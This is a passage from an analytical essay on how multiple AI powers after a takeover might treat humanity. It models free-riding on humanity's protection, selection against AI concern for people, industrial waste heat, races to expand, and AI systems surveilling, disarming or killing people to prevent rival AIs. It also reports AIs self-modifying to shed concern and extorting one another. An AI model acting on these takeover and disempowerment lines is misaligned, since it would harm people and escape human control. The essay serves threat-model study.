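| One person controls everything | $400 | $100 trillion − $400 | 0 |
| Equal shares, no coordination | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
| Equal shares, with coordination | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

The more a person spends on basics, the less satisfaction each additional dollar adds. At $400, another dollar adds 0.025, the same as a dollar of private projects, so a person acting alone stops there and spends the rest on projects. A dollar for the shared good adds only 0.000000000005, so nobody buys any. But if all 10 billion people agree to match each other, every dollar a person gives becomes $10 billion. That adds 0.05 to the person's satisfaction, twice as much as a dollar of private projects, so they all stop buying projects and cut their basics to $100.

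Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505. But the agreement is hard to maintain, because somebody who secretly kept their $10,000 while everyone else paid would reach about 755. Each person values private projects 5 billion times as much as the shared good, so with fewer than 5 billion people even perfect coordination would produce nothing.

### Twenty systems with the same small concern

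Forethought wrote about people and other future decision-makers with shared moral goals. This section extends the model to a balance of AI systems that care slightly about people, which Forethought does not do.

Suppose 20 AI systems own equal shares of everything, and each values a unit spent on people at a fraction *m* of a unit spent on its own projects. If they all agree to match each other, each unit a system gives up brings people 20 units, which the system values at 20*m*. It therefore gains by agreeing only if *m* is more than one twentieth. The systems would spend everything on people if *m* were 0.06 and nothing if it were 0.04. If *m* were one millionth, they would gain by agreeing only if there were more than a million equal systems.

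This threshold is much higher than Christiano's trillionth because the two measure caring differently. *m* is the value of a unit spent on people, whereas the trillionth is a share of the budget. The formula also treats both values as linear, so the millionth unit is worth as much as the first. Forethought tried other kinds of preferences and found that coordination never reduced spending on the shared good, but spreading power more widely sometimes did. The table shows spending on people when AI systems own 100 units in total.

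| How each system values people | One system | 20 systems without an agreement | 20 systems with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, at 1% of its own projects | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear, at 10% of its own projects | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| It always gives 1% of its resources | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Diminishing returns: √*x* + 0.1√*g* | 1.0 | 0.05 | 16.7 |

In the last row, *x* is a system's spending on itself and *g* is everyone's spending on people. A single owner of 100 units spends 1 on people because another unit for itself would add little. Each of 20 owners with 5 units gives less because it still has good uses for its units and benefits from what the others give. Together, the 20 owners spend a twentieth as much on people as the single owner would if they have no agreement, and almost 17 times as much as the single owner would if they have one.

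People don't always get more from an agreement among many systems than from a single owner. Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and each system needs 1 unit for itself, has no use for more, and would rather have that unit than 20 units for people. A single owner keeps 1 and spends 99 on people, while 20 owners keep 20 and spend 80. And if AI systems give a fixed share of their resources, as Forethought thinks people roughly do today, people get the same amount however many systems there are and whatever they agree to.

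Nobody knows which row would describe real AI systems. The third is closest to what Christiano has in mind, and in it people can rely on a tiny but steady share. The last row probably offers the most realistic hope, because keeping people alive and comfortable is a limited task. An AI system may care a great deal about spending the first billionth of its resources on people and hardly at all about spending a second billionth.

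### Making an agreement hold

Governments usually solve the free-rider problem by taxing everybody. Forethought considers this the best solution for the far future too, so it wants power spread widely but under a government that can still collect taxes. AI powers in a balance have no government above them, so they would need a voluntary agreement.

The AI systems could use an assurance contract, in which each party contributes only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone to sign, nobody can free-ride, but a single refusal voids it. If each system independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing, such a contract succeeds 37 percent of the time among 100 systems and 82 percent of the time among 20. A lower threshold allows for some refusals but makes free-riding possible again, because a party's signature matters only if the contract would otherwise fall one short. In one of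 Forethought's examples, 1,000 people each value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1 percent of a dollar spent on their private projects, and the contract needs 90 percent of them to sign. In equilibrium it succeeds only about a third of the time, even though each signatory would get $9 of benefit for $1. An assurance contract would therefore be easier to achieve among 20 AI systems than among millions of parties.

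AI systems might also stop caring on purpose. If a system expects that others will ask everyone who cares about people to pay, it can save money by changing itself so that it no longer cares. It can then honestly refuse, and the others pay for something it used to want. All the systems have this incentive, so they may all change themselves, and then nobody pays. The organisers could announce in advance that they will ask every system that ever cared to pay, but each system could try to change itself before the announcement. This problem is much more serious for AI systems than for people, who can't easily switch off a preference.

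However, if AI systems can inspect each other's code, they can trust promises to pay for people's safety as readily as promises to divide up what people own. Which agreement they reach depends on whether they care about people more than they want people's property.

Similar systems may have another way to cooperate. Suppose the 100 systems in the first example are copies of one model. Each can expect the others to reason as it does, so if it decides to contribute 1 unit, it has good evidence that all 100 will. It would then give up 1 unit for a benefit of 3, so it contributes. Forethought makes this argument about agents throughout the universe that cannot communicate with each other, and notes that it works only for agents who accept this way of reasoning. But if one copy doesn't care about people, probably none of them does.

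### When some systems don't care at all

Some kinds of protection need only one provider. A single AI system could pay for people's food even if the other 19 were indifferent. Other kinds need every system's cooperation, because any one system can undo them, for example by releasing a disease or poisoning the air.

Having many systems helps if people need only one of them to care, and hurts if they need all of them to. Suppose each of 20 systems has an 85 percent chance of caring about people, independently of the rest. At least one almost certainly does, but there is only a 4 percent chance that all of them do. If the systems were trained similarly, both figures would be closer to 85 percent, but adding systems would still raise both the chance that at least one cares about people and the chance that at least one doesn't mind killing them.

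Redwood Research gives a related reason why caring a little about people may not be enough to keep them safe. If many AI systems are racing to expand and can't coordinate, and sparing people would take a substantial part of any one system's resources, each may expand without sparing them, even though most would prefer that none did.

The systems that care could pay the others to hold back. Suppose 17 of 20 systems would each give up as much as 3 units to keep people safe, while the other three would each save 2 units by doing something that kills them. Together, the 17 would give up as much as 51 units, but they need to offer the three only slightly more than 6 in total. They have to split the payment, so the free-rider problem returns, but the sum is small enough that an agreement is plausible.

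Such payments can encourage extortion. Once the three indifferent systems learn that the others will pay up to 51 units, they can ask for much more than the 6 they give up. A system that had never considered harming people could also threaten to do so just to get paid. Forethought notes that coordination around a shared goal may make a group easier to threaten with something that all its members dislike. People are safer from extortion if the systems that care about them are known to retaliate rather than pay. These systems would again need to share the losses, because otherwise the one that retaliates bears them while the others benefit.

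### Whether competition would remove concern

In Mohseni's model, generous systems grow more slowly than selfish ones, so they could eventually become insignificant by comparison. How long this takes depends on how much they spend on people. If a system spends a share *e* of its growth on people, it doubles only 1 − *e* times for each doubling of a rival that spends nothing. After *t* of the rival's doublings, the system's size relative to the rival has fallen by a factor of 2^(*et*), so it halves every 1/*e* doublings.

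Growth has physical limits, so it is possible to estimate whether that is soon. Humanity's present energy use would have to double about 44 times to match the whole output of the Sun, and about another 66 times to match the output of a billion galaxies, or about 110 times in all.

| Share of growth spent on people | Doublings until half the rival's relative size | Relative size after 110 doublings |
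|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 100 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 93% |
| One millionth | 1,000,000 | 99.99% |

Competition would eliminate generous systems but have little effect on slightly kind ones, because luck, such as finding a better design a week earlier, would matter far more than a difference of one millionth. Christiano argues more generally that selection against such low levels of kindness is trivially weak.

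The table assumes that the share is constant, but it probably would not be. While most AI industry is still on Earth, people are using land and energy that it could use, so sparing them could mean giving up a lot of growth. A system that gave up 10 percent of its growth for the first 20 doublings would fall to a quarter of its rival's size, even if it gave up almost nothing afterwards. A caring system could avoid falling behind by waiting until the race was over to be generous. That might be good for people who live in the distant future, but those alive now need food and air throughout. The best solution would be for all the systems to give up the same share, because none of them would then fall behind.

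Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection will make the most influential AI systems selfish. Selection needs only variation, copying and differences in success, and competing companies and armies supply all three. For example, an AI agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, so the first tends to win business and others copy it. AI generations can also be very short, which speeds up selection. In nature, species seldom make sacrifices for other species, and Hendrycks expects that AI systems will seldom make them for people.

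Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. Wolves evolved without human control, but people bred dogs to be friendly. Customers and regulators likewise want AI that is helpful and obedient. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which systems to copy, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which the environment determines which ones spread. They are more worried than Boudry and Friederich. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers bred animals for traits that didn't affect human control, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which may weaken that control.

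Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is true, but a chess program can only play chess, so it is poor evidence about systems that can run a company. Boudry argues more convincingly that a market with many different breeders is still not blind selection. But Boudry accepts that AI systems could become selfish if they went feral, reproducing without human supervision, and thinks this will probably happen to some of them eventually. Boudry expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones, much as antivirus software contains computer viruses.

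In a balance among independent AI powers, the leading systems would be beyond human supervision. With no human breeder, Boudry's main argument would no longer apply. Two things might still preserve some concern for people. One is the lasting effect of past breeding. A reader of Boudry's essay points out that feral dogs are more likely to lick people than to bite them, because their ancestors were bred for generations. The other is that an AI system can act as its own breeder. When it designs a successor or copies itself, it can deliberately preserve its concern for people and check the copy for errors, which no animal can do. It has a reason to do so, because a successor without that concern would not protect what the system cares about.

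Training could remove AI systems' concern for people before any of this happens. Christiano takes seriously the argument that evolution shaped human feelings before people were clever enough to work out when kindness would benefit them, whereas developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent. If the training tasks repeatedly punish a system for being kind, it will eventually stop being kind. Training that rarely puts kindness in conflict with success would leave kindness largely intact.

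### Cooperation that leaves people out

In a December 2025 talk, Beren Millidge offers a more hopeful view of competition. Human kindness, friendship and sense of justice came out of fierce competition, because groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't. Even anger is useful, because it makes people punish cheats. Millidge therefore expects that many competing AI systems could develop similar values if they have roughly equal power, can gain from working together, remember how others have behaved and can communicate well. The systems must also be unable to calculate exactly when betrayal would benefit them, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing.

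AI systems in balance might meet most of these conditions among themselves, but they would not meet the first one with people, who would be far weaker. They might also eventually have nothing to gain from working with people. A commenter on the talk compares such systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, although a world of only corporations would be dead. Millidge agrees in the discussion that "this cooperation doesn't have to involve humans".

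Another commenter distinguishes caring about friends for their own sake from being friendly for gain, which ends when the gain does. Competition among AI systems could easily make them friendly to people for gain. But any remaining concern has to be for people's own sake, since by then they may have nothing to offer.

Millidge has few firm proposals, but one is to make as many AI systems as possible care about people, so that they can form a coalition against those that don't. This would also help with free-riding. If 15 of 20 systems refused to trade with any system that didn't contribute its share, even an indifferent system would contribute as long as it gained more from the trade. But a system that refuses to trade loses the gains from trading, so each of the 15 may leave it to the others. Another proposal is to connect human brains directly to AI systems, so that people become members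 of their society rather than outsiders the systems care about.

### Concern for the wrong thing

An AI system can care about people in a way that harms them. Yudkowsky and Soares list examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page that accompanies their book. A system might grant every wish, including the first one someone makes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s, or let them develop but steer them towards what it finds appealing. If it decided that nearly all animals are people and count equally, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal.

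Another argument is that an AI system's preferences would interfere with each other. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive. An AI system that wanted to preserve humanity might make similar improvements to people, and a small preference for leaving them as they are would not stop it.

The list shows that many kinds of concern would be bad for people, but not how likely each is. Christiano's reply to Soares also applies here, since a system that asks people what they want and listens to the answer would avoid most of these outcomes. Greenblatt thinks AI systems are unlikely to actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition. In Redwood Research's notes, he estimates that such motives add about an 8 percent chance of mass deaths after a takeover.

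What AI systems care about matters even more when there are many of them. Forethought points out that when a large group pools its resources, what its members all care about may matter more than how strongly each one cares. They might agree to fund something worthless or harmful, such as excessive punishment of wrongdoers.

Suppose that, of 20 equal AI systems, 6 want people to live as they choose and 14 want as many contented human-like minds as possible, which take the fewest resources to make as software. To each system, a unit of resources used for its goal for people or minds is worth 10 percent of a unit used for its own projects, however many units have already been used. If the 14 each contribute one unit, each gets a benefit worth 14 × 0.1 = 1.4 units, so they gain by pooling their resources. If the six did the same, each would get only 6 × 0.1 = 0.6 units, so they contribute nothing.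 The 14 then build their software minds and may want the land and energy that people use. The six would support human freedom without the others' help only if each valued it at more than a sixth as much as its own projects.

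## Harm to people as a side effect of AI industry

AI systems indifferent to people could still kill them by building factories. Factories take up land, water and energy, and their waste changes the air and the climate. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano called climate damage from rapid industrial growth a more important and more plausible danger than AI systems enclosing the Sun.

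Some of this harm would come from AI companies lawfully outbidding people for things they need. The rest would come from pollution, which has no market price because the air and the climate have no owner who could refuse to sell them.

### Prices and pollution

Suppose a farmer earns 20 cents from each cubic metre of water, and a chip factory earns $5. The owner of the local water rights sells to the factory, so the farm closes and food becomes more expensive in the nearby town. Nobody breaks a law and the owner gets richer, but the poorest families in the town eat less.

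In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects bidding of this kind to begin as soon as AI can run robots well. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so physical goods would at first become more expensive. Binder thinks the boom might also bring more people into factory work for a while, and their wages would help them keep up with prices. Pensioners and people who could not do the work would face the higher prices without those wages.

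People may have died before because others outbid them for food. Two to three million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. The economist Amartya Sen argued that there was only slightly less rice than usual, and that wartime spending in Calcutta had pushed the price of rice far above what rural labourers could pay. Other scholars think the shortage was worse than Sen believed. But if Sen was even partly right, many labourers starved because buyers in Calcutta, who meant them no harm, could pay more.

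Pollution harms property owners as well as people who own nothing. Farmers are paid when they sell land to an AI company, but not when warming caused by AI industry ruins their harvest. AI systems could therefore ruin human property even if they never took any of it without paying. Farmers could try to sue, but if twenty AI powers heat the same atmosphere, they can't show which one caused their crops to fail.

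Outdoor air pollution already kills around four million people a year, even though the people who cause it breathe the same air. Polluters and lawmakers sometimes act quickly when they suffer too. In the hot summer of 1858, the stench of sewage in the Thames reached the Houses of Parliament, and within weeks Parliament passed a law to pay for new sewers. AI systems do not breathe, so they would have less reason to act. Companies like those in Critch's production web could use up the oxygen without harming themselves.

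### How much heat Earth can take

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat. We can judge how much this matters by comparing humanity's energy use with the sunlight that warms Earth. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, and Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, use 633. Averaged over a year, these are 19 and 20 terawatts (trillions of watts). Nachtrieb and Smith also calculate that about 173,000 terawatts of sunlight reach Earth, which reflects 30 percent and absorbs the remaining 121,000.

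Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If industry adds a fraction *f* to the heat from the Sun, that temperature rises by a factor of (1 + *f*)^(1/4). Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, which gives the following results.

| Doublings of energy use | Terawatts | Compared with absorbed sunlight | Warming from this heat |
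|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 0.01 °C |
| 6 | 1,280 | 1% | 0.8 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | 3 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 11 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 67% | 40 °C |
| 13 | 163,840 | 135% | 69 °C |

After 12.6 doublings, industrial heat would equal the sunlight Earth absorbs. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water after a little more than 14 doublings. Their result implies a starting temperature of about −18 °C, the temperature Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from 15 °C, reaching the boiling point would take about one fewer doubling.

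People would be in trouble long before that, because with 11 or 12 °C of warming, most would live in places that were sometimes too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors. The formula leaves out effects that would add to the warming, such as extra water vapour and melting ice. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies simple models of this kind to Earth-like planets where energy use keeps growing exponentially, and traces the effects, which begin with harm to living things and end with the loss of liquid water.

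The table applies to energy from fuels, nuclear fusion or power stations in space that beam energy down. Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because they mostly collect sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. An AI industry could avoid overheating Earth by using them, but it would displace people because the panels need so much land. If panels deliver 40 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, six doublings would require 32 million square kilometres of them, slightly more than the area of Africa. Eight doublings would require 86 percent of all land.

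Carbon dioxide could do serious harm earlier than waste heat. People emit about 38 billion tonnes a year by burning fossil fuels. If energy use doubled every year for six years with the same mix of fuels, emissions over those years would total about 4.8 trillion tonnes. At the usual estimate of 0.45 °C per trillion tonnes, that would warm Earth by about 2 °C, compared with 0.8 °C from the waste heat. The heat would also fade soon after the machines stopped, but much of the carbon dioxide would remain for centuries.

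### How fast the doublings could come

Binder's estimate uses US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today a company that builds more factories also has to find workers for them. If robots could do all the work, factories could produce their own workforce, and the economy could reinvest most of its output in growth. Binder finds that output could then double in about a year with 2017 production methods, or in well under two years if construction takes as long as it does now.

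Growth would be slower at first. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If each later doubling took a year, six doublings would take about ten years. This period would begin only when AI can do the work people do, and Binder does not predict when that will be.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) estimates a similar initial speed by comparing what US factories produce with what they are worth. It also predicts that growth will accelerate, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more. If the first doublings take a year each and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first six take four and a half years and the next six take just over one year.

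Forethought thinks robots and other machines might eventually double in number within days or weeks. As evidence, it cites rats, which can double in number in about six weeks, and fruit flies, which can do so in days. These examples show that complicated things can copy themselves quickly, but machines also need industrial plants such as steelworks to reproduce, and animals don't. Forethought calls the work a rough research note and says it is not very confident in the methods.

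| Doubling time | Six doublings | Heat equals absorbed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 years | 28 years | 58 years |
| 2 years | 12 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 13 years |
| 6 weeks | 8 months | 17 months |

The slowest growth rate in the table, about 15 percent a year, is the rate at which Nachtrieb and Smith expect AI's electricity use to keep growing. They acknowledge that expensive electricity or more efficient computers could slow this growth. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, Naudé (2026) estimates that growth would reach a thermodynamic limit about 26 years after superintelligence is invented, which is close to the result for a two-year doubling time.

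Robots are not yet multiplying at close to the faster rates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production doubles about every three years on average, and that it can't grow much faster until new factories open. Existing suppliers of precision gears could support about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, about 30 times current output. Energy use might also grow more slowly than output if machines became more efficient.

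Forethought expects energy rather than raw materials to limit the number of robots on Earth, and warns that Earth would become uninhabitable if it produced much more energy than it receives from the Sun. The limit for people is far lower. Forethought's example of a full Earth has 100 trillion robots running on 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches it, which is 10,000 terawatts, or nine doublings of today's energy use. Generating that much power from fuel would warm Earth by nearly 6 °C, and the solar panels described above would need 250 million square kilometres to generate it, which is more than Earth's total land area.

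### What sparing people would cost

Christiano estimated that AI systems would gain only a trillionth to a billionth of their resources by killing people. The main drawback of sparing people would be slower growth, since industry would have to keep Earth livable while it expanded. He guessed that the delay would be "more like a month than a year".

Because the universe is expanding, roughly one five-billionth of the galaxies that a civilisation could reach move out of range each year. A month's delay would therefore put about one sixty-billionth of them out of reach.

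Soares adds that AI systems might burn the biosphere for fuel. He roughly recalls that burning everything alive on a square metre of ground yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. AI systems would gain this energy once, and Christiano calls the gain a rounding error compared with the delay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky estimated in 2024 that leaving Earth its sunlight would take about half a billionth of the Sun's output, which is within Christiano's range. Yudkowsky expects AI systems that don't care about people to refuse even that, but he doesn't dispute that keeping people alive would take few resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough for everybody.

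The 800 gigawatts cover only the energy in people's food. If people lived in shelters and ate crops grown under lamps, with 1 percent of the electricity ending up as food, feeding everyone would take about 80 terawatts, four times humanity's total energy use today. But after ten doublings of energy use, that would be 0.4 percent of the total.

In Redwood Research's notes, Ryan Greenblatt gives figures close to Christiano's. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Preserving Earth's environment would probably use less than a billionth of all resources. Housing people in shelters would use less, and scanning their brains and running them as software might use only a trillionth. A system with a very slight concern for people might therefore boil the oceans and keep everybody in shelters.

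Greenblatt guesses that if AI systems had already seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions, there would be about a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it would kill everyone.

### Land for people

If everyone lived as densely as people in Bangladesh, at about 1,300 per square kilometre, the world's 8.3 billion people would need 6.4 million square kilometres. That is 4 percent of all land, or 6 percent if we leave out deserts, bare rock and ice. Bangladesh grows most of its own rice at that density, but most of the world could not do the same, because Bangladesh has fertile, well-watered soil that often produces two or three crops a year.

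Farms now occupy about 48 million square kilometres, a third of all land, mostly for livestock. If everybody ate only plants, about 10 million would be enough. People would then need about 16 million square kilometres for homes and farms, or 11 percent of all land.

Solar panels on those 16 million square kilometres could produce about 650 terawatts. This is 11 percent of what panels could collect from all land, but less than two trillionths of the Sun's output. Estimates that people would use a billionth or a trillionth of available resources therefore apply only once AI industry had spread through space. A patient AI system could disregard the larger share people would use before then, but Greenblatt notes that an impatient one might find even a month's delay unacceptable.

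### The race to expand

A single AI system in control of everything could wait a month and lose only a sixty-billionth of what it would otherwise have. It would bear the whole loss itself, and no rival could take advantage of the delay.

A system with rivals loses far more from the same delay. Suppose 20 equal AI systems are expanding, their industries double every six weeks, and each system's share of industry when they leave Earth determines its share of everything afterwards. If one system pauses for a month to keep Earth livable and the others don't, its share falls from 5 percent to about 3. It loses 38 percent of what it would have had, which is over 20 billion times the fraction the single system loses. With a doubling time of one year, it would lose about 5 percent of what it would have had, which is still billions of times the single system's fraction.

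In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the possibility of doublings that take a week. At that rate, each rival would be 20 times as large as the system that paused.

Each of the 20 systems would keep its 5 percent share whether all of them paused or all of them raced, so if all raced, people would die and no system would gain. But a system that raced alone would increase its share to 8 percent, and one that paused alone would fall behind, so each has a reason to race whatever it expects the others to do. This is a commons problem, like that of herders who each add animals to a shared pasture until the grass is gone. Even if a system's concern for people were strong enough to make it wait as a single ruler, it could be billions of times too weak to make it wait when it has rivals.

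Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI system that moves a couple of days faster than the others can gain a much larger share of resources, even though the speed does not increase the total in the long run. Soares doubts that AI systems would fight over resources for long, because he expects one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly. No system gains such an advantage in a stable balance of power, which is the future optimists hope for, so this danger is worse there than under the single dominant system they fear.

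Some forms of restraint would delay growth by much more than a month. Binder estimates that, at today's production costs, an automated economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every two years rather than every year. In four years it would grow fourfold, while a rival that burned coal would grow sixteenfold. An economy that spent half its output on people would double every 20 months, so after five years it would be a quarter the size of a rival that reinvested everything.

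Governments would face the same pressure. Binder thinks they would find it very hard to stop the expansion entirely, because some country would always be tempted to allow it.

The calculation with 20 systems assumes that a small lead lasts forever, but it may not if defence is easier than attack or if a slower system can rely on allies. The systems could also agree in advance on who gets which parts of space, regardless of who arrives first. Each would then lose almost as little from a month's delay as a single ruler would.

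### Space, heat limits and reserved land

Industry in space could grow without warming Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, and machines in orbit can radiate their heat straight into space. Nachtrieb and Smith call collecting solar power in space "the obvious next step" if AI's demand for energy keeps growing, though Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which would profit from it.

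AI systems could start moving industry into space before Earth has overheated. Putting a million tonnes of equipment into orbit with today's largest rockets would take roughly a thousandth of the energy humanity uses in a year. Building factories in space that can copy themselves would be harder. Until those factories grow as fast as factories on Earth, an AI system racing against others has reason to build in both places.

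Much later, so many solar collectors might surround the Sun that they blocked Earth's light. They would still give off heat, so Earth might stay warm, but crops can't grow in infrared light. Somebody would have to leave a gap for sunlight or provide lamps. Either would use far too few resources to decide a competition between AI systems, so at that stage even slight concern for people could be enough to get this done.

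AI systems might also agree to limit the heat they produce on Earth because their machines need cooling, but machines tolerate more heat than people do. Many computer chips work at 70 °C, while people die within hours if they can't keep their bodies near 37 °C. A limit that suited machines might therefore allow ten or more doublings of heat output, whereas people would need a limit nearer six.

Suppose 20 systems agreed to limit their total power use to 1,200 terawatts, or 60 each. Together they could still use 60 times as much energy as humanity does now. A system that secretly doubled its share would warm Earth by less than 0.04 °C, so it would hardly suffer from its own cheating. But the cheating would be hard to hide, because satellites can measure the heat that leaves a region. Rivals could therefore check compliance without reading each other's code, although they would still have to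 be willing to punish cheaters.

Reserving land would protect people from being outbid. Antarctica is a precedent. Rival states agreed in 1959 to set aside their territorial claims there, and they have banned mining since 1998. They have given up little so far, since mining under the ice would be very expensive. Reserving fertile land close to rivers and power lines would be a greater sacrifice. A reserve would not keep out heat or carbon dioxide, so people living on it would still need a limit on both, or sealed buildings in which to live and grow food.

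## People as possible makers of new rival AI systems

Even if AI systems would lose little by leaving people enough land and clean air, they could still have a reason to fear people. Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a serious opponent to the first even if humanity alone might have no chance against it. Soares thinks it would be easier to kill people than to watch them forever while they looked for ways to evade surveillance.

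The argument has three premises:

1. People keep the means to build a new superintelligence, such as chips, electricity and knowledge.
2. The newcomer could catch up with the existing systems, or at least do them serious harm.
3. Stopping people costs less than living with the risk.

Even if all three are true, killing people may not be the best way to stop them. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that people build a rival that makes the existing systems lose 100 units, an expected loss of 1 unit a year. If monitoring uses 0.2 units a year and prevents 99 percent of the danger, the systems lose only 0.21 units a year in total. Killing everyone would then save them 0.21 units a year rather than 1, but they could also face retaliation from other AI systems and would lose whatever people still produced.

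Soares and Paul Christiano disagree about how many resources it would take to monitor people. Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from people. If so, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough reason to spare them. But Christiano also thinks weak AI systems might find it hard to make sure people were no threat without killing them.

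### Whether a newcomer could catch up

If a single AI system gained a decisive advantage, as Soares expects, any system people built later would start too far behind to catch up. The argument about new rivals is therefore stronger in a balance of power, where no system has a decisive lead.

How long a newcomer would take to catch up with the existing AI systems depends on how much faster it improves. If the existing systems are 1,000 times as capable and double in capability every six months, a newcomer that doubles at the same rate never catches up. One that doubles every three months gains two doublings a year and needs about five years to close the ten-doubling gap. A newcomer might well improve faster than the existing systems, since copying a known method is easier than discovering one, but five years would give the others plenty of time to notice. It would also need hardware. Once everyone's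 software is close to the best possible, a newcomer with 1 percent of the world's chips may never have much more than 1 percent of the power.

However, a newcomer can upset a balance without catching up. In the earlier example, states A, B and C had 40, 30 and 30 units of strength, and a fourth party with 25 could tip the balance. People with only 1 unit of their own would matter a great deal if they could build an AI system with 25.

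### Why existing systems might close entry

A would welcome a newcomer that was certain to take its side, because together they would have 65 units against the 60 held by B and C. But if the newcomer joined B and C instead, A would have 40 units against their 85. When nobody can predict whose side a new system will take, all three have reason to prevent anyone from building it.

Nuclear powers have done something similar. The United States and the Soviet Union were enemies, but they worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which recognised five nuclear states and barred other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons by the 1970s. Only nine have them now, partly because of the treaty.

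States that agreed not to build nuclear weapons kept the right to civil nuclear power, and in return the nuclear states promised to pursue disarmament. More than half a century later, the nuclear states still have thousands of warheads. AI systems might similarly offer people excellent AI services if they agreed not to build AI of their own. The systems might also promise to limit their own power, but people would have no way to enforce that promise.

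Nuclear powers have also broken with one another to strengthen a friend. France helped Israel build a reactor in the late 1950s, and China later helped Pakistan with its weapons programme. An AI bloc that was falling behind might likewise give people chips to build it an ally. People would then regain leverage but also become a target, because the other blocs would want to attack before the new system was ready.

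Even when all the AI systems want to stop people from building new rivals, each may leave the work to the others. If effective monitoring took 5 units of resources a year and each of 20 systems gained 2 units a year from it, they would gain 40 units together, but none would fund it alone. This free-rider problem also makes it harder for AI systems to fund people's safety, but here it would protect people from surveillance.

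The same problem favours violent methods that use few resources. If one of the 20 could end the threat by using 1 unit to kill most people, it would gain by acting alone. Other systems could deter it only if they cared enough about people, or feared the precedent enough, to punish it.

### Ways of stopping people

| Response | Cost to AI systems | What people keep | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
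| Killing them | A war at first, little once AI systems are far stronger | Nothing | Conquest |
| Removing chips and factories | A raid, followed by inspections | Most property, but not advanced computing | Conquest if by force |
| Permanent monitoring | A running cost that falls over time | Property, but not privacy or the ability to build AI | Conquest if people cannot refuse |
| Buying them off | Payments for as long as people could build AI | Their property, the payments and the option to start again | Exclusion, unless a threat lies behind the offer |
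| Outpacing them | Almost nothing extra | What they own, but a shrinking share of influence | Exclusion |

A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay argues that several superintelligent AI guards for each person would not use much energy. If five guards each ran on 20 watts, as a human brain does, they would together use about as much power as the person's body. Guarding all of humanity would then take 4 percent of the energy people use today, or 0.004 percent after ten doublings of energy use. But if each guard needed 1,000 watts, guarding everyone would take twice as much energy as humanity now uses. Early AI systems would have to be more selective. Five 1,000-watt guards for each of the million people best able to build AI would need only 5 gigawatts in total.

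Removing chips would be simpler than watching people. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, so there would be few places to seize. People could keep older chips for phones, hospitals and banks. But if the computing power needed to build a dangerous system halved every year as methods improved, a limit of 10,000 chips would have to fall to about 10 within a decade. The limit could fall more slowly if the existing systems were also getting stronger.

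Banning particular projects but leaving people their chips would be less effective. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments after early signs that they might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its computing power for reinforcement learning on these models fell by another 59 percent in the following week, but growth in similar work on other models made up for about 85 percent of the reduction. This was one company following its own rules for a week, but people trying to evade a ban would have even more reason to move their chips to other projects.

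An attack on factories can also make people more determined. Israeli jets destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Saddam Hussein responded by expanding a secret weapons programme. AI systems that had destroyed people's chip factories would probably also have to watch those people afterwards.

Paying people not to build AI would avoid a fight, but an agreement with most governments would not bind a small group that still wanted to build it, so some monitoring would be necessary. People would also have reason to doubt that the payments would last. Libya gave up its nuclear programme in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. Once people had dismantled their factories and forgotten how to run them, AI systems would have no reason to keep paying. People would therefore do better to ask for land or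 shares at the start than for a yearly payment.

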